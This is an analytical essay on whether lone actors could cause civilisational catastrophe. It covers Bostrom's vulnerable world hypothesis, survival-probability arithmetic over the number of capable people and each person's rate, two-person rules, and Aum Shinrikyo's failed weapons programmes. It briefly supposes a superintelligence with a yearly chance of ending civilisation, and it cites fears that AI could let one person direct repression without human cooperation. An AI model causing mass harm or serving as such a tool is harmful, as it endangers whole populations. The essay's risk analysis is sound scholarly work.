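# When safety depends on everyone's restraint: the base rate of malicious acts and the case for optimism

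## What it means for safety to depend on everyone's restraint

Most large-scale destruction in history has needed an army or a state. A single-actor catastrophe is one that a single person or small group could cause without anyone else's consent. Where one is possible, safety depends on how many people are able to cause it and how many of those would choose to. Writers on global risk broadly agree that very few people want mass harm, but they disagree about how reassuring that is. Some argue that a tiny share of a very large population is still many people. Others think such people are so rare, and so rarely competent, that the danger is slight.

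The best-known statement of the worry, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), begins with a thought experiment called "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. Building a bomb from that idea takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that a bomb could instead have been made with a battery, a metal object and some glass.

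In Bostrom's alternative history, Szilard tries to keep the discovery secret, but he can only persuade colleagues to stay quiet by telling them why, which spreads the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. After a few cities had been destroyed, the authorities would try to confiscate glass and batteries, enforcing the ban with informants, police raids and on-the-spot executions. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version, in which people abandon the cities and live without electricity. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build one.

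Physics was not bound to make nuclear weapons difficult to build. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that the energy in a nuclear explosion is surprisingly cheap. If electricity could be turned efficiently into a blast, it would cost about $50,000 per kilotonne at wholesale prices. The scarcity of the material needed for a bomb is what protects us.

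For a population's cities to survive easy nukes, every person able to build the device would have to refrain, this year and every year after, or somebody would have to stop each one who did not. Roads and markets work tolerably well with some cheats because the good conduct of most people makes up for the bad conduct of a few, but adding more people who would never destroy a city does nothing to offset one who would.

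### The argument in steps

Set out as premises, the pessimistic argument runs:

1. Some act is catastrophic, either on its own or when a few hundred people each commit it.
2. Many people can perform it.
3. They choose independently.
4. A few of them would choose to perform it.
5. Nothing reliably stops those few.
6. So, sooner or later, it will happen.

A technology can meet the first premise in two ways, because Bostrom allows ease and destructiveness to trade off. It can make moderate harm extremely easy, or extreme harm moderately easy. Easy nukes do the former. One bomb does not end a civilisation, and one person would struggle to deliver hundreds, but Bostrom thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city.

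"Independently" in the third premise has two meanings. The first is that nobody needs permission to act. The hundreds of bombers in Bostrom's scenario never have to meet, agree or recruit, whereas a war needs thousands of people to go along with it. The second is statistical, that knowing one person's choice doesn't help predict another's. The argument depends mostly on the first meaning. Statistical independence simplifies the calculation, but Bostrom himself gives a reason to doubt it, since one such attack would put the idea in everybody's mind. If people imitated the attack, his conclusion would be even bleaker.

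The step from the fourth premise to the conclusion is probabilistic. Bostrom says the conclusion "almost follows" from the law of large numbers, the rule that in a big enough sample, the share of people who do something will be close to each person's chance of doing it. If each of a billion people has a one-in-a-million chance of acting, about a thousand will act. The one-in-a-million figure has to come from evidence about people, not from the law. If the true figure were one in a trillion, most likely none of the billion would act.

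### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom generalises this into what he calls the vulnerable world hypothesis: if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu.

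The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present world order, described by three features. The first is limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. The second is limited capacity for global governance, as no dependable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. The third is a large population of actors with the ordinary human range of motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and some would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

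Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom argues that there is also some anarchy at the bottom, among individuals, because even well-run states do not prevent every murder and rape. Societies tolerate that failure because a murderer can usually kill only a few people. Bostrom asks what would happen if states failed in the same way but each offender could do vastly more harm.

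The hypothesis is conditional, so it does not imply that civilisation is doomed. A world could leave the default condition, though Bostrom thinks this would take far stronger policing and global governance. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but it seems to him unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

To show why confidence would be misplaced, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each thinly coated in oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. Once they learn enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a hot spark, they can set the sands alight, and the burning magnesium will strip more oxygen out of the air and spread. The danger would have sounded absurd to them before they learned the chemistry. Nielsen also names a rough opposite of Bostrom's claim,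 the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that it is extremely unlikely that anyone will reach capabilities that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even with policing and governance as they are. He sees a continuum of positions between the two.

A world could be friendly because there is no easy way to cause mass destruction, or because there are several and people leave them alone. Its safety depends on human motives only in the second case.

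### The apocalyptic residual

Bostrom calls people who would not show this restraint the "apocalyptic residual". They might be motivated by ideological hatred, nihilistic destructiveness, revenge for perceived injustice, an extortion plot, delusion or mental illness, or curiosity about what would happen. He thinks it plausible, though he gives no data, that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and cannot be deterred, which would mean more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

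Several people on that list do not want mass death for its own sake. The extortionist wants money or concessions but may have to carry out the threat, and the curious person may hardly have thought about the victims. So the residual is larger than the set of omnicidal people, who want to kill everyone or nearly everyone, and a survey that counted only people who say they hate humanity would miss part of it.

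Bostrom cites malicious hackers as evidence that such motives exist. Some have disabled city services to extract a ransom, while others seem to act from ideology or curiosity. He concedes that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would break into a computer. The example therefore supports the claim that motives vary, but it is little help in estimating how many people would use such a weapon.

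The people who make up the residual can also change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković warns against treating it as a fixed list of people, any more than the richest one per cent is, and complains that Bostrom pays little attention to what puts someone in it. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction. His most developed example is fictional, the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so the proposal is best taken as a hypothesis. Even without it, if experience makes people willing to do such things, the share of such people can rise or fall.

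### The optimistic reply

The short reply is that almost nobody wants to cause mass harm, and even fewer people could. In *Enlightenment now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2018) presents this as a series of shrinking fractions. He starts with the proportion of people who want mayhem or mass murder, narrows it to those who could devise an effective cyber or biological weapon, and then to "the sliver of that sliver whose schemes will actually succeed". He adds that only some of the successful schemes would end civilisation, and that life would go on after the rest, whether they were a nuisance, a blow or a disaster.

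In an essay adapted from the book, Pinker grants that nobody can promise that a cataclysm will never happen, and he counts nuclear war and climate change as real and unsolved threats. But he objects to long lists of exotic dangers, such as teenagers brewing a genocidal virus in their bedrooms. He argues that people think events are likely when they can easily picture them, and that a probability of .01 or .0001 for a highly improbable event in a complex system is little more than a report of how confident the assessor feels. This is a fair warning about Bostrom's figure of one in a million, and it applies equally to anyone who calls such small fractions negligible without having measured them.

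Pinker and Bostrom both treat the risk of mass harm as a product of fractions. Pinker's product is small because several of the fractions are small: people who want to kill usually lack the skill, and skilled attempts usually fail. In the easy nukes scenario, anyone can build a bomb that works, so the risk depends on the fraction of people who want to. Bostrom can therefore accept Pinker's account of the present and still fear a technology that makes skill unnecessary. Pinker's reply would hold for that technology only if the wish for mass harm were rare enough by itself, or if people with that wish seldom had the ability to act on it.

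### Four terms, and an everyday case

Pilots reported 10,994 laser strikes on aircraft in 2025, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's notice *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row* (2026). In these strikes, someone on the ground points a laser at a plane or helicopter and dazzles the crew. One person can do this with little money, but almost everyone refrains from it.

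The *base rate* is how often something happens in a given population over a given time, before you know anything about a particular case. For laser strikes in the United States, it is about 11,000 reported strikes a year, or roughly three for every 100,000 residents. The *capable population*, N, is the number of people who could commit the act. Suppose, for the arithmetic, that 110 million Americans could get a suitable laser. The *per-person rate*, p, is the chance that one capable person commits the act in a given year. If a different person commits each strike, p is one in 10,000. The *total hazard*, Np, is the number of such acts to expect in a year, which here is 11,000, or about thirty a day.

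A person picked at random from the capable population is 99.99 per cent likely to behave well this year, but pilots still encounter lasers every night. Aiming a laser at an aircraft is a federal crime, and the FAA can also impose civil penalties of up to $11,000 per violation, but the agency still counted at least 5,663 incidents every year from 2016 to 2024.

In the laser case, the total hazard comes from a count of reported strikes. If only 11 million people had suitable lasers, p would be one in 1,000, but pilots would report the same number of strikes. Nobody has a count of civilisation-ending acts, so their total hazard has to be estimated by multiplying separate estimates of N and p, and a tenfold error in either produces a tenfold error in the result. We also can't reuse the p of a lesser offence because, as Bostrom says about hackers, fewer people will commit a graver act. Bostrom's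 one in a million is a share of people with no time period, whereas p is a chance per year, so converting one to the other requires an estimate of how long a willing person waits before acting.

### Malice, accident and incentive

Some of the people who dazzle pilots presumably mean no harm, and catastrophes can also happen without anyone wanting them. Bostrom distinguishes these catastrophes from deliberate ones. He uses easy nukes to illustrate a Type-1 vulnerability, where destruction has become so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause it.

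A catastrophe can happen by accident, without any residual of people willing to cause one. In 1954 American scientists tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in it would contribute nothing. Twelve years earlier Edward Teller had raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations correctly indicated that it would not. If the mistake had been in those calculations instead, well-meaning people could have ended life on Earth. Bostrom's Type-0 category covers technologies with a hidden flaw of this sort, which even well-coordinated people would use because they believed the benefits outweighed the costs.

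Ordinary people can also cause harm when their incentives push them toward it. If a nuclear first strike were safe for whoever launched it, two frightened governments might each rush to strike first (Type-2a). If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is, billions of drivers and farmers could wreck it together, each adding an insignificant amount (Type-2b). In these cases the rare malicious person hardly matters. Bostrom remarks that global warming would be no problem if only a small fraction of the people who can drive cars did so.

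Someone wholly persuaded by Pinker's argument that very few people are both willing and able to cause mass harm could therefore still worry a good deal about accidents and bad incentives. What follows is mainly about malice, including how many people would choose mass harm and how many of those could bring it about.

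## From a small chance per person to a large chance for everyone

The total hazard Np is the expected number of laser strikes a year, and aviation continues despite eleven thousand of them. When a single act could end civilisation, we need to know the chance that nobody commits it this year or in any of the next hundred. That chance also depends on N and p.

### The survival formula

If one capable person has a chance p of acting this year, the chance that this person refrains is 1 − p. If two people choose independently, the chance that both refrain is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and for N people it is (1 − p)^N. Each further year multiplies the result by the same factor again. So the chance that all N people refrain for t years is:

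survival = (1 − p)^(Nt)

The exponent, Nt, is the number of person-years. The formula gives 3,000 people over ten years the same chance of survival as 30,000 people over one year, because both make 30,000 person-years.

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p. The logarithm of the survival chance is therefore close to −Npt, which gives a version that is easier to use:

survival ≈ e^(−Npt)

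This chance falls to one half when Npt equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, so the median survival time is roughly 0.7/(Np) years. The mean is longer, at 1/(Np) years, because a few civilisations last a very long time.

Suppose 3,000 people can each end civilisation and p is one in a million a year. Np is then 0.003, and the median survival time is 231 years, but catastrophe could come much sooner or later. The chance of catastrophe is about 3 per cent in the first decade and 26 per cent in the first century, and there is a 10 per cent chance of lasting more than 760 years. A civilisation that survives the first 231 years has an even chance of surviving the next 231, because the formula assumes the annual risk stays constant.

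### Who counts as capable

That example comes from *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) by John Sotos, a physician and US Air Force colonel. It uses the model from his earlier paper, *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), which concluded that biotechnology gives human civilisation a median survival time of decades to centuries. The 2021 essay holds p at one in a million a year and varies N. The median survival time is 23 years with 30,000 capable people and 3.8 years with 180,000.

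The 180,000 figure is roughly the number of people who wrote five or more articles between 2008 and 2015 with "genetic techniques" as a major keyword. Sotos uses it as a proxy for the number of people with sophisticated knowledge of the field, but admits that such knowledge has no clear definition.

The count is surely much too high as an estimate of N. Under Sotos's own rule, N includes only people who know how to collapse civilisation, and publishing on genetics takes far less knowledge than that. Much of the research under that keyword doesn't involve microbes. An author may have contributed only the statistics or supervised the laboratory, and some will have left research by now. The count also misses capable people who don't publish, but there are probably too few of them to offset the overcount.

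Sotos considers the objection that knowledge is not enough without money to hire staff and buy equipment, so he also counts the fortunes that could pay for a project at various prices. The table lists his counts together, with p = one in a million. Sotos gives the medians for the four largest groups, and the other three follow from the formula.

| Who counts as capable | N | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
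| People who could each start a nuclear war | 2 | 347,000 years |
| People and families with $50 billion | about 24 | 29,000 years |
| People and families with $10 billion | 228 | 3,000 years |
| People and families with $1 billion | 2,755 | 251 years |
| Molecular biologists, smaller example | 3,000 | 231 years |
| Molecular biologists, larger example | 30,000 | 23 years |
| Authors of five or more papers | 180,000 | 3.8 years |

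Going by the author count or by the $50 billion fortunes makes a difference of a factor of 7,500, with p unchanged throughout. (A billionaire who hires scientists also needs those scientists to go along with the plan, and that lowers the risk further in a way the table ignores.)

The other input, p, is no better supported. Sotos gives no data for his rate of one in a million a year, though he thinks it is probably too low. It is much more pessimistic than Bostrom's one in a million because it applies every year. Over a forty-year career, it gives each capable person a 1 in 25,000 chance of acting. If one capable person in a million acted once in a forty-year career, p would be one in 40 million a year, and the median for 180,000 people would be about 154 years rather than 3.8. Only counts of real attempts can help to choose between such rates.

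### A larger N against a smaller p

N and p affect survival only through their product, so a tenfold rise in the number of capable people cancels a tenfold fall in each person's willingness to act. Thirty thousand people with a p of one in ten million have the same 231-year median as 3,000 people with a p of one in a million. Neither the rarity of malice nor the number of capable people is therefore enough on its own to judge the risk.

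The effect of a larger N depends on the p of the newcomers. If 27,000 people join the original 3,000 and each newcomer has a p of only one in 100 million, Np rises from 0.003 to 0.00327 and the median drops from 231 years to 212. The tenfold rise in N makes such a large difference in Sotos's examples because he gives every additional person the same p as the rest.

If N keeps growing, we have to add up the yearly hazards. Suppose N starts at 3,000 and doubles every ten years, with p at one in a million. The median time to the first act is then about 41 years instead of 231, by which time there are about 51,000 capable people. Making everyone ten times less likely to act would lengthen the median from 231 years to 2,310 if N stayed constant, but only from 41 years to 73 if N doubled every decade. That gain is roughly the time N takes to grow tenfold, which is 33 years at this pace. N can't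 exceed the world's population, but it would take more than twenty doublings to get there from 3,000.

The same calculation gives a better result if the hazard falls over time. If the total hazard began at 0.003 a year and halved every ten years, the hazards of all future years would add up to about 0.043, and the chance of never having a catastrophe would be about 96 per cent. The pessimistic conclusion that a catastrophe will happen "sooner or later" follows only if the yearly hazard does not fall fast enough for its total over all future years to stay finite. Sotos recommends working on both factors, by limiting who can use the most dangerous technologies and by making people less likely to use them. He credits efforts of both kinds with containing the nuclear threat for 75 years.

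*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives a more recent estimate of the effect of a growing N, using a model based on historical cases and expert judgement. In this model, if AI systems raised by 10 percentage points the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 per cent to 1 per cent. By the survival formula, the median wait for such an epidemic would fall from about 460 years to about 70. Even 1 per cent is far below the roughly 16 per cent a year that Sotos's 180,000 people imply, although Righetti is considering a lesser disaster.

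### Failed attempts, defences and survivable acts

Sotos defines his P as the chance that a person ends civilisation in a given year, so it already covers wanting to, trying and succeeding. An estimate that starts from the number of people who would try must also include the chance of success. If one attempt in a hundred worked, the median for the 3,000 people in the first example would be 23,100 years. A defence that stopped nine attempts in ten would multiply the median by ten, as would a tenfold fall in p. Sotos doubts that biological defences can keep up with attackers, but that affects only the size of the multiplier, and the formula works with any value.

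A constant multiplier is itself a simplification. Attackers can learn from failed attempts, and so can the people trying to stop them.

The formula also leaves out anything after the first act. Righetti puts the additional harm in the AI scenario at 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing that by the 0.85-percentage-point rise in the yearly chance of an epidemic gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. An epidemic of that size would be terrible, but civilisation would survive it and could suffer another. For acts like these, the expected number of acts and the damage from each are more informative than the time until the first. Bostrom's easy nukes scenario is similar, because it takes hundreds of bombs to bring down civilisation.

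### When choices are not independent

Suppose each of a million people has a one-in-a-million chance of committing a malicious act in a given year, so that the average is one act a year. If they choose independently, the chance of a year with no act is about 37 per cent. Suppose instead that acts come in bunches of ten, because each first attacker inspires nine others. To keep the average at one act a year, a bunch must come once in ten years on average, which raises the chance of a year with no act to about 90 per cent. For a fixed average, imitation therefore makes years without an act more common, but it also increases the number of acts in the years that have any.

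The average can rise if an act inspires imitators who would otherwise never have acted, as Bostrom fears. How much this matters depends on how much damage one act does. If the first act ends civilisation, nobody is left to copy it, but if ending civilisation takes hundreds of acts, copying may bring the number that high.

### People who differ

Most molecular biologists presumably have a probability p of committing mass murder that is far below the average, and a few have one far above it. For a given average, these differences make survival less likely, but usually by very little.

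Suppose again that a million people have an average p of one in a million. If everyone has the same p, the chance of surviving a year is 36.79 per cent. If a thousand of them each have a p of one in a thousand and the rest would never act, it is 36.77 per cent. If ten people each have a one-in-ten chance of acting and the rest would never act, it is still about 35 per cent. Spreading the risk unevenly has a large effect only in extreme cases. If one person is certain to act this year and no one else would, the average p is still one in a million, but the chance of survival is zero.

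Sotos uses this to simplify his model, counting someone with a hundred times the ordinary P as a hundred ordinary people. Adding up these equivalents gives a new N, and the formula for equal rates works as before. He restricts the method to cases where nobody's P exceeds about 0.1, at which point the error in the underlying approximation is about 5 per cent.

A single exceptional person can still dominate the sum. For the 2,755 billionaire people and families, Sotos calculates a median of 251 years when each has a P of one in a million. If one of them instead has a P of 15 per cent, the median drops to 4.2 years. A survey that measured P correctly for all the others but missed that one would be almost useless for estimating the median.

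This also weakens Sotos's conclusion about which technology to worry about. He argues that the risk comes mostly from whichever technology the most people could use to end civilisation, which he takes to be biotechnology, and he counts only two people who could do it with nuclear weapons. If everyone were equally likely to act, those two would add little to the risk from thousands of others. But if each of the two had a one-in-a-thousand chance a year of starting a nuclear war, together they would add as much hazard as 2,000 of his biologists. There is no reason to expect equal rates, because governments can have incentives to fight that no lone biologist has.

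### Not knowing p

Not knowing the average p is different from knowing that p varies between people. Suppose a million people could end civilisation and all share the same p. The evidence leaves a 90 per cent chance that p is one in a billion and a 10 per cent chance that it is one in 100,000. The probability-weighted average is very close to one in a million, and putting that into the formula gives a 37 per cent chance of surviving the year.

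This is the wrong answer. If p is one in a billion, the million people produce one act in a thousand years, and civilisation survives the year with a probability of 99.9 per cent. If p is one in 100,000, they produce ten acts a year and survival is about 1 in 22,000. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives:

0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.90

So the expected chance of survival is 90 per cent. Over a century, the correct calculation gives 81 per cent, while using the averaged p gives less than 1 in 10^40.

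The averaged p overstates the risk because almost all of it comes from the worse possibility. Once p is high enough to make catastrophe nearly certain within a year, raising it further barely lowers the chance of survival but still raises the average. When people differ in how dangerous they are, the dangerous and the harmless live in the same world, and survival depends on all of them. But if the uncertainty is about a rate that everyone shares, only one of the possible rates is real, and it is most likely the mild one.

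Sotos says his assumption of a uniform P is "more general than it may seem", because he can convert any set of unequal rates into an equal one. This holds for known differences between people, but not for uncertainty of this kind. A single known rate p would have to be about one in 9.4 million to match the 90 per cent chance of lasting the first year. At that rate the chance of lasting a century would be about 1 in 41,000, when it should be 81 per cent, and no change to N would correct the mismatch.

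The 90 per cent should offer little comfort, because the example also includes a one-in-ten chance that the median time to disaster is 25 days. But the example does show that an average rate cannot support a confident prediction of disaster when the average comes mostly from the small chance of a very bad case. This problem matters in practice because estimates of p can easily differ by factors of a thousand or more.

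### The same mistake about aliens

Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) describes a similar error in the Fermi paradox, discussing a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. The galaxy has so many stars that even a tiny chance of a civilisation arising at each would seem to give thousands of civilisations nearby, yet we see none. Like the argument about malice, this multiplies a tiny chance by a huge number. The usual calculation, the Drake equation, multiplies together a single best estimate for each of several factors. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord object that this leaves out how uncertain each factor is. The average number of civilisations can be large even when there is a good chance that we are the only one.

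Sotos proposed a different solution, that civilisations destroy themselves with biotechnology before they can spread to other stars. He calculated that only one civilisation in 10^24 would remain after 80 median survival times, because half of those left are lost in each. But this assumes that all civilisations face the same hazard. If one in a thousand had found a way to keep its hazard close to zero, about one in a thousand would remain, which is 10^21 times as many as he calculated.

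The mathematician Joshua Cooper had earlier proposed much the same solution in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013). He argues that any species that reaches space will almost immediately use its computers to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry, and will destroy itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. But a less deadly pathogen would leave survivors, and calculating the time until extinction can make a civilisation look much safer than it is.

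Suppose, for illustration, that 10 billion people each had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a pathogen that killed half the population, and that the survivors' numbers grew by 2 per cent a year. Attacks would begin at a rate of a thousand a year, and the first would come after about nine hours on average. Each attack would also halve the rate of further attacks, but if the deaths were immediate, the population would still fall to 10 million in about a year. Growth of 2 per cent would not balance the losses until the population was close to 300,000.

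However long people lasted after that, there would be only enough of them to fill one medium-sized city, and what most people would call civilisation would have collapsed long before. Sotos's medians measure the time until the first successful attack, and in this example that median would be about six hours.

### Whether one more dangerous actor matters

Sotos's 2021 essay uses the survival formula to argue that a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than humans in virtually every field, would matter little if many people could already end civilisation. He treats it as one more actor on the list. Going from N actors to N + 1 shortens the median survival time by

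0.69/(N(N + 1)p) years

so the loss falls roughly with the square of N. If 3,000 biologists can already end civilisation, the 3,001st actor costs 28 days of median survival, whether that actor is a machine or a person. If there are already 30,000, the next one costs less than seven hours.

The algebra is correct, but a shorter loss of lifespan doesn't mean a smaller addition to the danger. Each new actor adds p to the total hazard, one in a million a year, whether there are 3,000 others or 30,000. The loss in years shrinks because the existing actors have already shortened the lifespan. By the same measure, taking the capability away from one of 30,000 biologists gains less than seven hours and hardly seems worthwhile, even though taking it away from all of them would remove the whole danger.

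Sotos allows that a superintelligence might be much more dangerous than a biologist. If its P were a hundred times higher, it would count as a hundred biologists, which he thinks would hardly be newsworthy. Yet adding a hundred biologists to the original 3,000 shortens the median by more than seven years.

He then considers a machine with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year. He means this figure to be generous, since researchers on global risk surveyed in 2008 put the chance of a superintelligence killing a billion people by 2100 at 5 per cent in total. The machine adds as much risk as 50,000 biologists. In a world with 3,000 capable biologists, it would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. In a world with 180,000, the median would fall from about 3.9 years to 3.0, a loss of ten months.

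Over the coming year alone, however, the machine would raise the chance of disaster by about 5 percentage points in the first of those worlds and by about 4 in the second. Sotos is right that the added risk has a limit, because a probability cannot exceed one. If people already have a 99 per cent chance of ending civilisation within twenty years, nothing can add more than one percentage point to that. But this limit makes the machine unimportant only if the human danger is both enormous and permanent.

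Sotos wants governments to reduce that human danger first because it already exists. His case for this priority also rests on his view that biotechnology will give many people the means to end civilisation before a superintelligence arrives, and on his very high estimates of N and p. The shrinking loss of lifespan from the machine adds little support. If his preferred policies succeeded and no human could still end civilisation, the same machine that had shortened civilisation's lifespan by ten months would leave it a median of only 14 years.

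## How many people a catastrophe needs

The survival formula assumes that one willing person is enough to cause a catastrophe, but many terrible acts need more. The *number of hands*, k, is how many people must take part for a destructive act to succeed.

When one person is enough to cause a catastrophe (k = 1), every capable person has to refrain. A good election result needs only a majority to cooperate, however badly the other voters act. Many harmful acts fall between these cases because they require a certain number of people to join in, such as the two officers who launch a missile or the thousands of police and clerks who carry out a purge.

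Suppose each of a million people independently has a 64 per cent chance of behaving well. If safety requires only a majority to behave well, it is practically certain, because about 640,000 people will, give or take a thousand. If it requires everyone to behave well, it is practically impossible, since even a group of ten would all behave well only about 1 per cent of the time.

### The red and blue buttons

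The 64 per cent comes from a poll about a puzzle in which a majority must cooperate. YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026) surveyed 1,112 American adults that May and asked half of them to imagine that everyone in the world votes privately by pressing a red or a blue button. Everyone survives if more than half press blue, but if fewer than half do, only those who pressed red survive. Sixty-four per cent chose blue, 19 per cent chose red and 17 per cent were not sure.

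The other half of the sample got the same question with yellow in place of blue and purple in place of red. In this half, 62 per cent chose yellow and 24 per cent purple. The differences between the two versions are within the sampling error, so the colours mattered little overall. Among Republicans, 49 per cent of those offered blue chose it, compared with 63 per cent of those offered yellow, perhaps because blue is the Democrats' colour. But each half included only about 160 Republicans, so this difference could easily be noise.

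If the whole world answered like this sample, everybody would live, even if all the undecided people pressed red. But we can learn very little from the poll about whether a world of easy nukes would survive, because a few hundred bombers could bring down civilisation, whereas blue can win even if well over three billion people press red.

The 19 per cent figure does not measure malice either. People who press red survive whatever happens, and if everyone pressed red nobody would die, so a cautious person who wishes no one harm might well choose it. If one American in a million did want everyone dead, the chance of finding at least one such person among the 562 who answered the red and blue question would be about 1 in 1,800. Respondents also risked nothing by answering, and people may choose differently when their own lives are at stake.

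### What a second person adds

Suppose again that a million people could commit some act and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being willing to in a given year. If the act takes only one person, the chance that somebody does it that year is 63 per cent.

Suppose the million people are instead divided into 500,000 fixed pairs, and both members of a pair must agree to act. If they choose independently, the chance that both are willing is one in a million times one in a million, or one in a trillion. With 500,000 pairs, the yearly chance of an act is about 1 in 2 million, more than a million times lower than when each person could act alone.

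This protection weakens sharply if one partner can influence the other. About one person in the million will be willing to act each year. If that person can persuade their assigned partner 1 per cent of the time, the yearly chance of an act rises to about 1 per cent, 20,000 times higher than with independent partners.

The pairs also have to stay fixed. If any two willing people were enough and they could find each other, the chance of a catastrophe in a given year would be 26 per cent, which is the chance that at least two of the million are willing that year.

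| What the act needs | Chance of an act in a year |
|---|---|
| Any one person | 63% |
| Any two willing people, who can find each other | 26% |
| Both members of a fixed pair, choosing independently | 1 in 2 million |
| One willing person, who wins over the assigned partner 1% of the time | 1% |
| One willing person, who wins over the assigned partner half the time | 39% |

Needing more people makes a catastrophe less likely only if each of them might refuse. If a willing person needs four others and has a 1 per cent chance of persuading each, all four will agree one time in 100 million. If the willing person needs nineteen others and has a 90 per cent chance of persuading each, all nineteen will agree about 14 per cent of the time. A plot with twenty members can therefore be far more likely to go ahead than a plot with five, depending on who recruits them and how.

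### Two-person rules for nuclear weapons

The American military requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. To launch a Minuteman missile, two officers in a control centre must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second crew in another control centre has to do the same.

The military also screens the officers and assigns their partners, so a malicious officer cannot choose a like-minded friend. This makes a crew more like a fixed pair than like any two people who find each other. But the officers spend long shifts together, and one could threaten or persuade the other. We therefore shouldn't expect the rule to reduce the risk by a factor of a million, though a reduction by a factor of a hundred or a thousand would still be worthwhile.

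The same officers train to obey a valid launch order promptly. The rule protects against a rogue officer but hardly at all against the person who issues the order, and an American president needs nobody's consent to issue one. This is presumably why Sotos counted only two people able to start a nuclear war, although launching the missiles takes many more. Those others do little to lower the risk from a president if nearly all of them will comply.

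Two people can also make the same mistake without either persuading the other. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles to Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty. According to *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020* (Pace, 2020), Petrov's job was to report an attack so that his superiors could retaliate. He decided the warning was false and reported that instead. A second officer looking at the same warning would have added safety only if he too had been prepared to doubt it.

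### Mass repression

A dictator also needs other people to inform on, arrest, guard and shoot the victims. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that this need limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, because people often refuse to be inhumane beyond a certain point. He fears that AI will remove this limit, since one person or a handful might operate an army of autonomous drones without anyone else's cooperation. He describes this as having too few "fingers on the button". He worries about this in democracies too, because their safeguards against turning the army on the public also depend on people who might refuse orders.

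He is right that k would fall, but history suggests that a large k has often been poor protection. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion of about 500 men offered to excuse those who did not feel up to shooting the Jews of Józefów, in occupied Poland. About a dozen accepted, according to the historian Christopher Browning. Others dropped out once the shooting began, but the battalion still killed about 1,500 people that day.

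One missile officer can stop a launch, at least for a while, by refusing to turn a key, but when a policeman refuses to shoot, the commander can usually pick someone else. The need for thousands of participants therefore protects a population only when enough of them refuse to leave the commander short of people, or when whole units refuse together. A government that did not need police and soldiers would not face even the risk of such refusals.

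### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo asked many people to help commit mass murder and went years without getting caught, even though involving so many people would seem to make detection likely. Bleek's *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* describes the sect's biological weapons programme as the most extensive uncovered outside a state.

Shoko Asahara, a yoga teacher, founded the sect in the 1980s. By the mid-1990s it had roughly 10,000 members in Japan and a larger, looser following in Russia. Estimates of its wealth run from hundreds of millions of dollars to more than a billion, much of it from members' donations and the sect's own businesses. The sect attracted graduates of good universities. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had been a graduate student in virology at Kyoto, and the chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in organic chemistry.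 Only a small inner circle worked on weapons, and most members knew nothing about it.

Asahara preached that an apocalyptic war was coming, and Nielsen (2024) writes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that the sect sought weapons to kill nearly all humans. Its attacks also had narrower purposes. In June 1994 members killed eight people by releasing the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were about to rule on a land dispute involving the sect. The March 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway was apparently meant to disrupt a police raid that the leaders knew was coming.

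Aum's biological programme failed. Between 1990 and 1995 the sect tried several times to spread botulinum toxin or anthrax in and around Tokyo, but these attacks are not known to have killed anyone. It also failed to get the nuclear weapons it wanted. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) treats its nuclear and chemical programmes as complex engineering projects. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues studied the sect's difficulties with the help of insiders in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), and some of the people interviewed were on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not deter the sect. A lone attacker would have had trouble paying for five years of failed attempts.

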